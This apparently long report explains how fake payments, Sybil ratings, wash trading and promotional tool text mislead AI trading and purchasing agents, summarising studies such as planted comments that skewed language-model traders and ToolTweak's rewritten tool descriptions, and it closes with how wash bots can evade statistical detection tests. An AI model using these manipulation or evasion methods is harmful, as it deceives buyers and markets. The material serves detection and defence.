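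Wang and Saxena expect false news to inflate volume in the same way and point out that this volume would be harder to flag than wash trading because the orders are genuine. They did not measure the effect and do not know how many agents it would take. Their survey of 15 trading schemes treats shared inputs and shared models as separate ways for an attack to spread, since agents with different feeds can still make the same mistake if they run the same model.

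In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US stocks lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes in response. Nobody has published an estimate of how many automated traders were involved.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied the problem in a simulated market where language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 and later fell to $90. After each round, the price moved in proportion to purchases minus sales. With honest information, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders.

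The researchers then gave every agent eight comments saying that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models were the only traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The comments also told the agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the attack relied partly on instructions. An unexplained rise in trading volume would be less explicit and could have a weaker effect.

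Adding more agents does not average out an error that they share. If each agent's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In a separate test of seven language models, Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Even an unlimited number of agents would therefore remove only about half the variance. More capable models had more strongly correlated errors, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

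*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models investment agents that serve millions of clients but run on a few companies' models. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. At that concentration, Kohli calculates, the agents' opinions vary about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients they have. Spreading the clients evenly over a very large number of companies would raise this only to the equivalent of 3.5 investors. Spreading them out would help more against an attacker who compromised one company's model, because such an attack did about 5.7 times as much damage in the concentrated market as in a diversified one.

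In Kohli's model, shared opinions mostly moved money from one asset to another and did not make market-wide crashes worse. Those crashes were caused by automatic selling rules that many agents followed at once. Shared opinions could still hurt buyers of a wash-traded token, because a false signal about a single asset only has to draw money into that asset.

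## Payment counts, reputation scores and ratings used to choose services and goods

Agents also buy data, software services and goods, and they often choose a seller by its number of paying customers or its ratings. Faking these payments and ratings can be even cheaper than wash trading a token.

### How an agent finds and pays for a service

x402 is a protocol for automatic payments over the web. Its name comes from an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how a purchase works:

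1. An agent asks a seller's server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorization for the payment.
4. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, a company that checks it.
5. The server prepares the forecast. The facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
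6. The server sends the forecast.

Nearly all payments are in USDC, a token designed to be worth a dollar, and many are for a cent or less. Each payment leaves a public record of the amount, the time and the two addresses, so anyone can count a seller's payments. The record doesn't show whether the server delivered anything, or whether the payer was an agent, an ordinary script or the seller.

Coinbase, the US exchange that created x402, runs a directory of paid services called the Bazaar, which agents can search in ordinary language. According to Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, a search returns at most 20 services, ranked partly by how well they match the query and partly by a quality score. The score takes into account how many distinct buyers a service had in the last 30 days, how many payments it received, how recently someone used it and how complete its description is. A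 newer version of the documentation adds that each result shows the service's 30-day counts of calls and distinct payers. The counts can therefore affect both which services an agent finds and which of those it chooses.

Coinbase lists a service after settling its first payment and hides it after 30 days without activity. A new seller with no customers therefore has a reason to buy from itself, much as minimum-volume rules gave token issuers a reason to pay for wash trades. A single payment of this kind may only be a test, but it still adds to payment counts.

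Other directories rely more heavily on payments. Graph Advocate puts services that have joined a public agent registry first, then sorts by number of payments and dollar volume. It lists each receiving wallet only once, which keeps one seller from filling the page but does not stop that seller from inflating its payment count.

### What it costs a seller to look busy

The forecast seller in the earlier example paid itself 19,700 times to reach 20,000 payments. At one cent each, those payments total $197, but the seller can reuse the same money. It can make them in 20 rounds by starting with $10 in the paying wallet, making up to 1,000 payments per round, and sending the money back from the receiving wallet before the next round.

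The main cost of wash trading a token is usually the exchange's fee. Here the facilitator pays the network fee. Wang and colleagues found that facilitators had spent about $202,000 on these fees in a sample of 119 million transactions, or 0.17 cents per transaction. At that rate, the seller's fake payments would cost the facilitator about $33 and the seller almost nothing, unless the facilitator charges for its service. The seller also doesn't risk having the payments intercepted, because each authorization names the recipient, or losing money to a price drop, as long as USDC stays at a dollar.

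Counting distinct buyers helps only a little, because the seller can put 20 cents in each of 1,000 wallets and have each make 20 payments. The wallets need no money for network fees, and the 1,000 transfers to fund them would cost $1.70 in total at 0.17 cents each.

A seller can also inflate its payment counts with wallets that belong to other people. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) gives the example of a spam service that promises free tokens for $1 and attracts 10,000 new wallets and $10,000. A good background-check service has 50 expert customers, who make 50 payments totaling $5,000. The spam service ranks higher by number of payments, number of buyers and payment volume. The paper proposes giving more weight to payments from payers with a good reputation.

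### One month's payments, measured three ways

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compares three figures for x402 payments over the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Data from Allium, a blockchain analytics company, showed about $3 million. Artemis, another analytics company, removed wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or moved money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

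Only the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million reflects wash trading, which gives a wash share of about 47%, assuming that Artemis and Allium started from the same payments. The drop from $24 million to $3 million must have another cause, such as a different definition or a mistake, because wash payments appear on the blockchain like any others and Allium's $3 million should already include them. Levine does not explain this drop, and counting it as wash trading would wrongly imply that 93% of the reported payments were fake.

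Artemis found a higher share by number of transactions, classing an average of 64% as "gamed" over the 91 days to 7 February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day (Jun, 2026, *x402 on Polygon*). For an agent that reads payment counts, this share matters more than the share of dollars. Outsiders cannot check the transaction figure because Artemis keeps its rules secret to make them harder to evade.

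Jun also describes a case that shows how hard the classification is. Between 18 and 31 January, Artemis counted about 3.6 million x402 transactions as real, including 2.2 million on the Polygon blockchain. Jun looked at Polygon's official facilitator addresses and found 2.1 million payments in total. Thirty new wallets had made 1.93 million of them. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address. The wallets made nearly identical numbers of payments each day, and their activity collapsed on 1 February.

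Artemis's filter seems to have counted most of these payments as real, perhaps correctly. The address belonged to a platform that charges agents each time they collect data from X and similar sites. One customer could have been running 30 programs on a fixed schedule, or someone could have spent about $19,000, or recycled a much smaller sum, to make x402 on Polygon look popular. Jun could not tell which from the blockchain alone.

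### Newer estimates with published rules

Three estimates from the second half of 2026 include a description of how payments were screened. The largest is from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs. The other two are from small monitoring sites, x402station (2026) and x402intel (*What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?*, 2026).

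| Estimate | Starting point | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, September | $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025 | Remove self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million remains |
| x402station, July | 661,060 calls in Coinbase's directory over 30 days | Flag services with at least 1,000 calls from one or two payers, at least 20,000 calls per payer, or payments to a server that gives no valid x402 response | 13.4% of calls flagged |
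| x402intel, October | Payments on the Base blockchain over 30 days | Count only payments it can match to a seller in its catalog | $32,900 counted |

These figures measure different things. Hodge's screen removes an honest new seller with nine customers but keeps a wash trader with ten wallets. A seller with three wallets can easily avoid x402station's rule. The site flagged only 19 of more than 91,000 services, so a few sellers can account for a noticeable part of the total. x402intel presents its figure as a minimum because it leaves out every payment it cannot match, but it would still count a cataloged seller's payment to itself.

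Visa gives another adjusted total, about $15 million across 109.6 million transactions since May 2025. In October, EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reported on a study of 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million. The researchers said their classifications did not establish intent, and neither does any rule that uses only payment records.

Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining $25.6 million came from agents. A loose test, which counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, gave 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. A strict test also required payers to show this pattern for months, and either to be in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. It gave 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both estimates may be too low, because an agent that always buys the same item at the same price fails both tests.

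A high payment count is weak evidence that other agents have chosen a service, though the payments could still come from satisfied customers who use ordinary scripts.

### Ratings in a public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It launched in January 2026 to help agents judge strangers before doing business with them. An identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. A reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and up to two optional labels, such as "trust" or "uptime".

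The standard bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around the ban by using a new wallet. Anyone else can rate the agent without having bought anything from it. The standard warns that Sybil accounts can manipulate an average over all reviewers. It relies on buyers to select which reviewers to count, but doesn't specify how.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and downloaded the files that the agents' tokens pointed to.

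To find Sybil reviewers, they looked up which address first sent each reviewer's wallet the currency needed for network fees. If another address had first funded that one, they followed the trail back to its start. They flagged reviewers who shared an original funder, including across blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
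| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Ethereum looks much cleaner than the other two, but most of its registered agents are placeholders. Buyers would be most likely to consider the 253 rated Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, and 205 of these (81%) had flagged feedback. Of those 205, 61 had only flagged feedback. The other 144 also had unflagged feedback, and when Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged records, the median score fell by 15.9 points.

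They conclude that attackers on Ethereum concentrate on inflating the scores of the most useful agents. BNB Smart Chain and Base show no such inflation. Removing flagged feedback from agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback raised the median score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. One group of 20 reviewers wrote about three quarters of all feedback on BNB Smart Chain, and most of their scores were exactly 70. This group may be rating agents automatically rather than promoting any of them.

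The 15.9-point fall is also hard to interpret because the numbers in the registry do not share a scale. Some reviewers give marks out of 100, while others enter 1 to report that a server is reachable, or record a response time or revenue in dollars. If an agent has one flagged score of 100 and one honest report of "reachable = 1", removing the flagged score lowers its average from 50.5 to 1, although both reports were favorable. Xiong and colleagues describe this mixing of scales as a flaw in the registry, and it may account for some of the fall they measured.

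### Possible errors in the Sybil flags

A shared funder does not prove that two reviewers are the same person. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay many customers from one wallet, so two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but an exchange's wallet is often an ordinary account. A company that gives its users wallets, or tests agents from several wallets of its own, could also trigger the flag without faking anything.

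The method can also miss Sybils if an attacker funds each wallet from a different source. Excluding smart contracts created another gap, which the researchers examined separately. On Base, they traced 80 reviewer wallets to one operator who had funded them through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. This pattern is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder alone.

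Xiong and colleagues do not report testing the flags against known Sybil reviewers, so their error rate is unknown. The flagged share is best read as the share of reviewers who might be connected. The study also does not show that anyone lost money by trusting a score.

ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counted ratings in late October 2026 without trying to establish who controls which wallet. Ten addresses had written 38% of the 817,827 ratings, and 89% of the 167,641 rated agents had only one rater. The average score for most agents is therefore one reviewer's opinion, though the count does not show how many ratings were fake.

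### How few ratings it takes

Even honest reviewers would give little protection if buyers used a simple average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

changes the average to any target t, because the registry accepts almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

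A buyer can prevent this by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100. An attacker then needs

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. Raising an agent with four ratings from an average of 75 to 90 takes 4 × 15/10 = 6 ratings. In practice, one was enough to bring the median agent to 90 on each of the three blockchains, since most had so little feedback. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

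Fabricating feedback also brings little financial gain so far. Among agents on Base whose x402 income Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, but little reason to run a large operation. People who fabricate feedback now may expect scores to matter more later, or hope that someone will reward them for being active.

Requiring proof of purchase should make fake feedback more expensive, but only if somebody checks the proof. About 99% of feedback on Ethereum and Base, and all of it on BNB Smart Chain, came with no evidence of a payment or completed task. On Base, 770 records did include a supposed proof of payment, but reviewers can fill this in as they like. Of these records, 92.6% were flagged, the same share as among records with no evidence. Even a verified payment may prove little if the seller is paying itself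 a cent at a time.

### How much shopping agents rely on ratings

The registry study measures the signals but not their effect on a buyer. The best evidence of that effect comes from shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated online shop called ACES and had three language models choose products in it. Each page showed eight similar products, such as staplers or fitness watches, in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, average ratings, numbers of reviews and badges.

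They then estimated how attractive each feature made a product. Leaving out a constant for each product, its attractiveness is

U = b₁ × rating + b₂ × ln(reviews) − b₃ × ln(price) + effects of badges and position

and the probability that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = e<sup>U(j)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>U</sup> over all eight products)

The table shows what this implies for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for reviews and rows follow from the published coefficients.

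| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

If a product has 100 ratings and an average of 4.3, then 17 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.4. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the higher average would double the product's chance of a sale, or let the seller raise the price by 67% and sell as often as before.

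When all the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated one in 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. Both models still chose it in most trials, so even this small an advantage in rating can help a seller.

Allouah and colleagues varied real-looking numbers and did not tell the models that any might be fake. The models saw only the average rating and the number of reviews, not the reviews or the reviewers, so they could not detect a fake rating. An agent that opened the product's page and read the reviews might do better. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may weigh ratings differently. An update to Gemini during the study changed which row it preferred.

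A seller can profit indirectly from fake activity by using it to win a badge or a better position. ACES assigned the "Overall Pick" badge at random, but a real shop might award it for high sales and good ratings, both of which can be faked. Fake payments can similarly raise a service's position in a directory that ranks services by payments. Showing the agent a plain list of data instead of a web page did not remove the advantage of a good position or the badge, and telling it to ignore position had little effect.

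Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for testing buying and selling agents, including how they respond to manipulation such as fake social proof (false claims that many others approve of something). Susceptibility to manipulation varied by model, and differences in performance widened as the market became more complex. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a test result applies to a different model or a more complex market.

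### Claims of popularity in a tool's description

A seller can also just claim that its service is popular. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of software tools. Adding a phrase such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" made them choose a tool 16 to 18 percentage points more often. Four kinds of praise together added about 43 points. In a smaller test on tasks that Wang had set aside, the combined praise still worked, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. When the two descriptions were identical, the models chose the first tool 72 points more often than the second.

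In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description, keeping the version that agents chose most often. When agents had five tools to choose from, the average selection rate rose from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model.

These attacks change what the seller says about a tool, whereas fake payments and ratings change what other people appear to have done. Changing the seller's text is cheaper, but a directory can block it more easily. Wang recommends hiding sales text from agents and showing them a tool's capabilities and limits as separate fields. That would remove an invented claim of 20,000 customers, but not 20,000 fake payments that the directory itself had counted.

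## Detecting wash trades when traders' identities are hidden

Blockchain payments include the addresses of the payer and the recipient. An ordinary exchange's public trade record doesn't name the traders, so nobody can tell from a single trade whether the same person was on both sides. Analysts instead look at many trades at once. If a bot produced a large part of them, their sizes or timing may differ from those of ordinary trading, and analysts can use the difference to estimate roughly how much of the trading is wash trading.

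Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, introduced three tests that need only the sizes of the trades.

### First digits

In many sets of numbers that range over several powers of ten, the first digit is more often 1 than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

A quantity has to double to grow from 1 to 2, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9 to 10. Growing numbers therefore spend more time with a low first digit. Leading zeros don't count, so trades of 0.014 and 1,400 bitcoin both have a first digit of 1.

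Suppose customers' trade sizes follow Benford's law, while a wash trader's bot picks sizes uniformly at random between 0.1 and 1 bitcoin. The first nonzero digit of the bot's trade sizes is then equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9.

| First digit | Customers | Bot | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 11.1% | 10.4% |
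| 5 | 7.9% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 11.1% | 7.8% |

The chi-squared statistic is a common measure of the mismatch. It is the sum over all digits of (O − E)²/E, where O is the observed number of trades with that digit and E is the expected number. For 2,000 trades in the last column, it is about 200. If the trades followed the law, the statistic would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time.

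A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a minimum order size or a popular trading program that always trades the same amount. With millions of trades, even a trivial mismatch is statistically significant, so the size of the mismatch is better evidence than its statistical significance.

### Round sizes

People like round numbers, so a chart of trade sizes should have peaks at round values. Someone who wants about half a bitcoin, for example, will usually order 0.5 rather than 0.4873. Cong and colleagues looked for these peaks at multiples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 of the basic unit for each currency. If the unit is 0.0001 bitcoin, 0.5 bitcoin is 5,000 units.

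A bot that picks trade sizes at random seldom picks a round number, so its trades fill in the distribution between the peaks at round numbers and make those peaks less prominent. Many honest trades also have sizes that are not round, because trading software often calculates an exact amount or splits a large order into pieces.

### Large trades

In established financial markets, the number of very large trades tends to follow a power law:

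P(size > x) = Cx<sup>−α</sup>

Here C is a constant, and α sets how quickly large trades become rare. If α is 1.5 and 1,000 trades are larger than 1 bitcoin, about 32 should be larger than 10 bitcoin and about one larger than 100. These points form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Cong and colleagues estimated α for each exchange and inspected the charts.

This test can miss wash trading, and it can also flag an honest exchange. An analyst has to choose the trade size at which the tail begins. If that is 1 bitcoin, a wash trader can add any number of smaller trades without changing the estimate of α. An honest exchange can fail if it limits the size of orders or if its few large customers split their orders.

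### Results for 29 exchanges

Cong and colleagues applied the tests to 29 exchanges, using trades in bitcoin, ether, litecoin and XRP from 9 July to 3 November 2019. They counted an exchange as regulated if it had a New York State license. They split the others by web traffic into a better-known group and a lesser-known group.

The regulated exchanges showed the expected patterns. The better-known unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and the lesser-known ones failed more than 60%.

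A failed test doesn't say how much volume is fake. To estimate that, the researchers used the ratio of uneven to round trades on regulated exchanges. If that ratio is b, the estimate is

wash volume = U − bR

where U is the volume of trades with uneven sizes and R is the volume of trades with round ones. Suppose b is 3 and an unregulated exchange reports $90 million in uneven trades and $10 million in round ones. The $10 million should come with $30 million in uneven trades, so the other $60 million is presumably fake, a wash share of 60%.

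By this method, the average wash share on unregulated exchanges was 77.5% and the median 79.1%. Cong and colleagues applied these shares to the whole industry's reported volume and estimated over $4.5 trillion of wash trades in the first quarter of 2020, excluding derivatives. That total is much less certain than the shares because it extends results for four currencies in 2019 to a different period and many other tokens.

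The estimate depends heavily on b. If customers of the exchange in the example used more trading software than customers of regulated exchanges, the right ratio for them might be 5, and the wash share would be 40% instead of 60%. Cong and colleagues adjusted for differences they could observe between exchanges, and the average estimate for the lesser-known group stayed above 70%. The estimates could also be too low, because any wash trades with uneven sizes on the regulated exchanges during the study would have made b too high. Coinbase, which had a New York license, was later fined over wash trading from some years earlier.

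Wash trading raised an exchange 46 places in CoinMarketCap's ranking when it made up 70% of reported volume. At that share, reported volume is more than three times real volume. The evidence that wash trading raised prices is weaker. Exchanges with more wash trading had higher cryptocurrency prices in the short term, but wash trading also tended to increase after prices had risen, so it is unclear how much of the price difference it caused.

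### Why an estimate needs known wash trades

Measuring how accurate these tests are requires ground truth, meaning a set of trades already known to be fake or real. The tape cannot provide this, however much data it contains. An analyst with ground truth can count how many fake trades a test misses and how many real ones it flags.

Exchanges sometimes admit to wash trading. In a 2020 settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades worth around 590,000 bitcoin. Researchers can use a total like this to check their estimate of wash trading on one exchange, but not their classification of individual trades.

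Leaked internal records from Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange that has since closed, identify the trader on each side of a trade. The researchers Aloosh and Li used them to find traders who had filled their own orders. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2021) report in *Competition and Product Quality* that Aloosh and Li concluded that a third of Mt. Gox's bitcoin volume was fake and that Benford's law was useful for detecting it. Cong and colleagues cite the work as confirmation of their own methods.

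Cong and colleagues note that a 2019 draft by Aloosh and Li had described wash trading on Mt. Gox as limited. Even when records name the traders, identifying wash trades can take judgment. An account's trades with itself are easy to count, but the records may not show whether two accounts were working together. Mt. Gox is also a single exchange from bitcoin's early years, and a test that worked there may do worse where software places most of the honest orders.

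### A much lower estimate

Amiram and colleagues studied 41 exchanges that accounted for over 90% of reported cryptocurrency volume on average. They too used Benford's law, but applied it to total volume and the number of trades in short intervals instead of to individual trade sizes. They also compared these totals with a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and counted sudden changes in the totals' pattern. They combined the three measures into a single score.

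The researchers had no known wash trades to test the score on, so they checked whether its values were plausible. The score was lowest for old, popular and regulated exchanges and among the highest for exchanges with reported cases of manipulation. A more convincing check used China's 2017 ban on cryptocurrency exchanges. Exchanges that moved to places with stricter standards had much lower scores afterward.

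Amiram and colleagues estimated an average wash share of 19%, compared with over 70% in Cong and colleagues' work. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tokens, since Amiram and colleagues included many smaller ones and found less fake trading in them. Their benchmark also matters, because for each pair of currencies they assumed that the exchange with the lowest score had no fake volume. If that exchange's true wash share was 10%, the method treats the 10% as normal and underestimates the wash share of every other exchange. Amiram and colleagues say their figure is probably too low for this reason. An agent correcting a reported volume of $100 million would get $81 million using the 19% average and less than $30 million using the 70% one, and both averages could be wrong for that particular exchange.

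Part of the study's evidence that competition encourages fake volume is that fake trading in a currency pair increased when a competitor started offering the same pair and decreased when one left. An increase of one standard deviation in the fake-trading score raised an exchange's estimated commission income by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations after three months, but after a year income was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations lower. Customers seem to have taken the fake volume for real at first, then learned from experience that the market was thinner than it looked. An agent that trades on a new exchange during those first months cannot rely on the exchange's reputation to judge whether its reported volume is real.

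### Volume compared with depth

Someone who can see both the order book and the record of trades can divide daily volume by depth. In the first section's example, 50,000 units of a token traded each day, and buy and sell orders within 1% of the midpoint totaled 2,000 units, giving a ratio of 25. A wash trader who adds 100,000 units of daily volume raises the ratio to 75.

Kaiko used this ratio to compare exchanges in 2024 and found that HTX and Poloniex had the most assets with ratios above 100. A fixed threshold is a crude test, and it would miss the token in the example even with a wash share of two thirds. The ratio also rises for legitimate reasons, such as when an exchange drops its fees and customers trade more often.

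Kaiko also compared trading in the same token across exchanges. In July 2024, volume in PEPE, a meme coin, rose on HTX while it fell on most other exchanges. On 3 July, HTX recorded 4,200 purchases and sales of exactly one million PEPE each, about three a minute. Trades on Kraken that day varied much more in size and timing. The identical sizes show that software was trading. The rise in volume on HTX, compared with the fall on most other exchanges, makes wash trading more likely, but neither pattern shows who owned the accounts.

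A wash trader can lower his ratio by spoofing as well, so the ratio is more reliable if the analyst counts only orders close to the midpoint and measures depth many times a day.

### Measures of complexity

Trade sizes and daily totals don't show the order in which trades happen. In *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures*, Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues (2026) studied trades in bitcoin, ether and XRP on Binance, Bitget, KuCoin and Kraken from April to June 2025. They calculated the price change, volume and number of trades for each minute, then measured how regular each series was and how closely the three moved together.

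One of their measures of regularity is sample entropy:

S = −ln(A/B)

B is the number of pairs of short stretches in the series that look alike, such as a pair of two-minute periods with similar numbers of trades. A is the number of those pairs that still look alike when each stretch is extended by a minute. If 600 out of 1,000 pairs still match, S is 0.51. If only 200 do, S is 1.61, and the recent past is of little help in predicting the next minute. In ordinary markets, busy minutes tend to follow busy minutes, and trades, volume and price changes all increase together when news arrives. A bot that trades at random times weakens both patterns.

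In mid-May 2025, the number of bitcoin and ether trades on Bitget rose sharply, but volume and price movements did not rise in proportion. Most of the additional trades were small. The number of trades became less predictable from minute to minute and less closely related to volume and price changes. The change was not visible in prices alone.

Zwydak and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent with someone artificially increasing the number of trades but does not prove wash trading. Software that splits large orders into many small ones could produce a similar pattern, as could a change in how the exchange reports trades. If the trades were fake, an agent that counts trades would have been misled much more than one that adds up volume.

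### The dispute over Kalshi's ether contracts

The September 2026 allegations about Kalshi's ether perpetual futures, which spread on X, were based on trade sizes. The Defiant's *One Size Dominates Kalshi's ETH Perp Volume* (2026) reported that nearly half of 120,000 trades from the exchange's public data had the same dollar size and made up 63% of the dollar volume. Crypto Briefing (2026) added that this dollar size stayed the same for hours while the price of ether changed, and that similar patterns appeared in Kalshi's other perpetual futures.

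Later that week, *CFTC Reviews Kalshi After $5B in Ether Perp Trades* (Kibue, 2026) reported that the CFTC was reviewing nearly a million trades of almost identical size, which totaled over $5 billion in a month. More than a third of all recent trades in the contract were for around $5,500. The CFTC had not decided whether to open an investigation.

This market would fail a first-digit test. If a third of trades are for about $5,500 and the rest follow Benford's law, about 39% of dollar amounts begin with a 5, compared with an expected 8%. But failing the test wouldn't show which side is right, because both agree that the sizes are unusual and disagree about the reason.

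Kalshi (2026) replied that the trades came from a market maker that it pays to keep orders in the book. In an example it gave of such an arrangement, a firm gets $100,000 a month for keeping a buy order and a sell order of at least $5,000 each, no more than 0.1% apart, in place 95% of the time. A firm like this would keep posting orders of the same dollar size. If the price of ether jumps on a larger exchange and the market maker is a fraction of a second late in raising its sell price, a faster trader can buy $5,500 of futures at the old price. If that price is 0.05% too low, the trader makes $2.75. The market maker then posts another $5,500 order, and the same thing can happen again.

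According to Kalshi, hundreds of traders profited in this way, and the market maker was wrong fairly consistently. Kalshi regards this as a sign of real trading, because neither side of a wash trade would expect to gain or lose. It also said that its software blocks traders from filling their own orders, that it bans wash trades between partners and monitors for them, and that it pays market makers for orders waiting to be filled, not for trading volume. Jump Trading, one of the firms reportedly involved, told reporters that it trades for profit and does not coordinate with others.

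The explanation fits the public data, including the constant dollar size, but so does a wash-trading bot with its trade size set in dollars. Other parts of Kalshi's reply are less conclusive than they look. Hundreds of traders may have taken part while a few firms did most of the trading. Colluding firms can also have gains and losses if the winner repays the loser outside the market.

This explanation also requires that the firm's losses were small enough, or the payments to it large enough, for it to continue. On $5 billion of trades a month, an average loss of 0.01% comes to $500,000, while a fee of $100,000 would cover an average loss of only 0.002%. Kalshi gave that fee as an illustration, and the real one may be much higher. A market maker can also earn something back from slower customers.

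Since July, Kalshi has also refunded trading fees on these contracts to firms that clear their own trades instead of going through a broker. Kalshi says its rules prevent anyone from being paid to trade more. But a full refund reduces the largest cost in the formula for fake volume to zero. Amiram and colleagues list free trading for the biggest customers as one way an exchange can encourage them to trade with themselves.

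The public data cannot settle the matter, as Crypto Briefing pointed out, but other records could:

| Record | What it would show if Kalshi is right | What it would show if these were wash trades |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the accounts on each side | Unrelated firms | A common owner, or firms with an agreement |
| Exact order times, alongside ether's price elsewhere | Fast traders buy or sell just after the price moves | Many trades with no price movement to exploit |
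| Payments and messages between the firms | Fast traders keep their profits | Profits return to the market maker |
| The market maker's contract | A fee for waiting orders that makes the losses tolerable | A reward that depends on volume |

Kalshi has the order times, the accounts and the contract. The trading firms have the records of payments and messages, which the CFTC could demand. If the tape shows which side's order was waiting, outsiders can do part of the second check by comparing each $5,500 trade with the price of ether on other exchanges a second later. If the faster side nearly always came out ahead, that would support Kalshi's account of how the trades arose, though it wouldn't rule out an agreement between the firms.

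An agent could misread the $5 billion in volume even if every trade was lawful. According to Kalshi, much of it came from fast traders racing to fill one firm's outdated orders, so it is a poor measure of how many people want the contract. Volume also doesn't indicate depth. A market maker that keeps $5,500 on offer can produce enormous volume over a month, but an agent that wants to buy $55,000 immediately will find only a tenth of that amount in the order.

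### Imitating ordinary trades

Cong and colleagues acknowledge that wash traders may adjust their methods in response to the tests. This would not take much skill, because a wash trader can download a day of trades from a regulated exchange and have a bot draw its trade sizes at random from that list. The fake trades will then have nearly the same distribution of first digits, preference for round numbers and proportion of large trades as the real ones.

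The estimate of wash volume fails completely if the bot makes the right share of its trades round. In the earlier example, the exchange had $40 million of real volume, $10 million of it round, and $60 million of fake volume, all of it uneven. If the bot makes $15 million of its trades round, the totals become $25 million round and $75 million uneven. The ratio of uneven to round volume is then 3, the same as on regulated exchanges, so the estimated wash share falls from 60% to zero.

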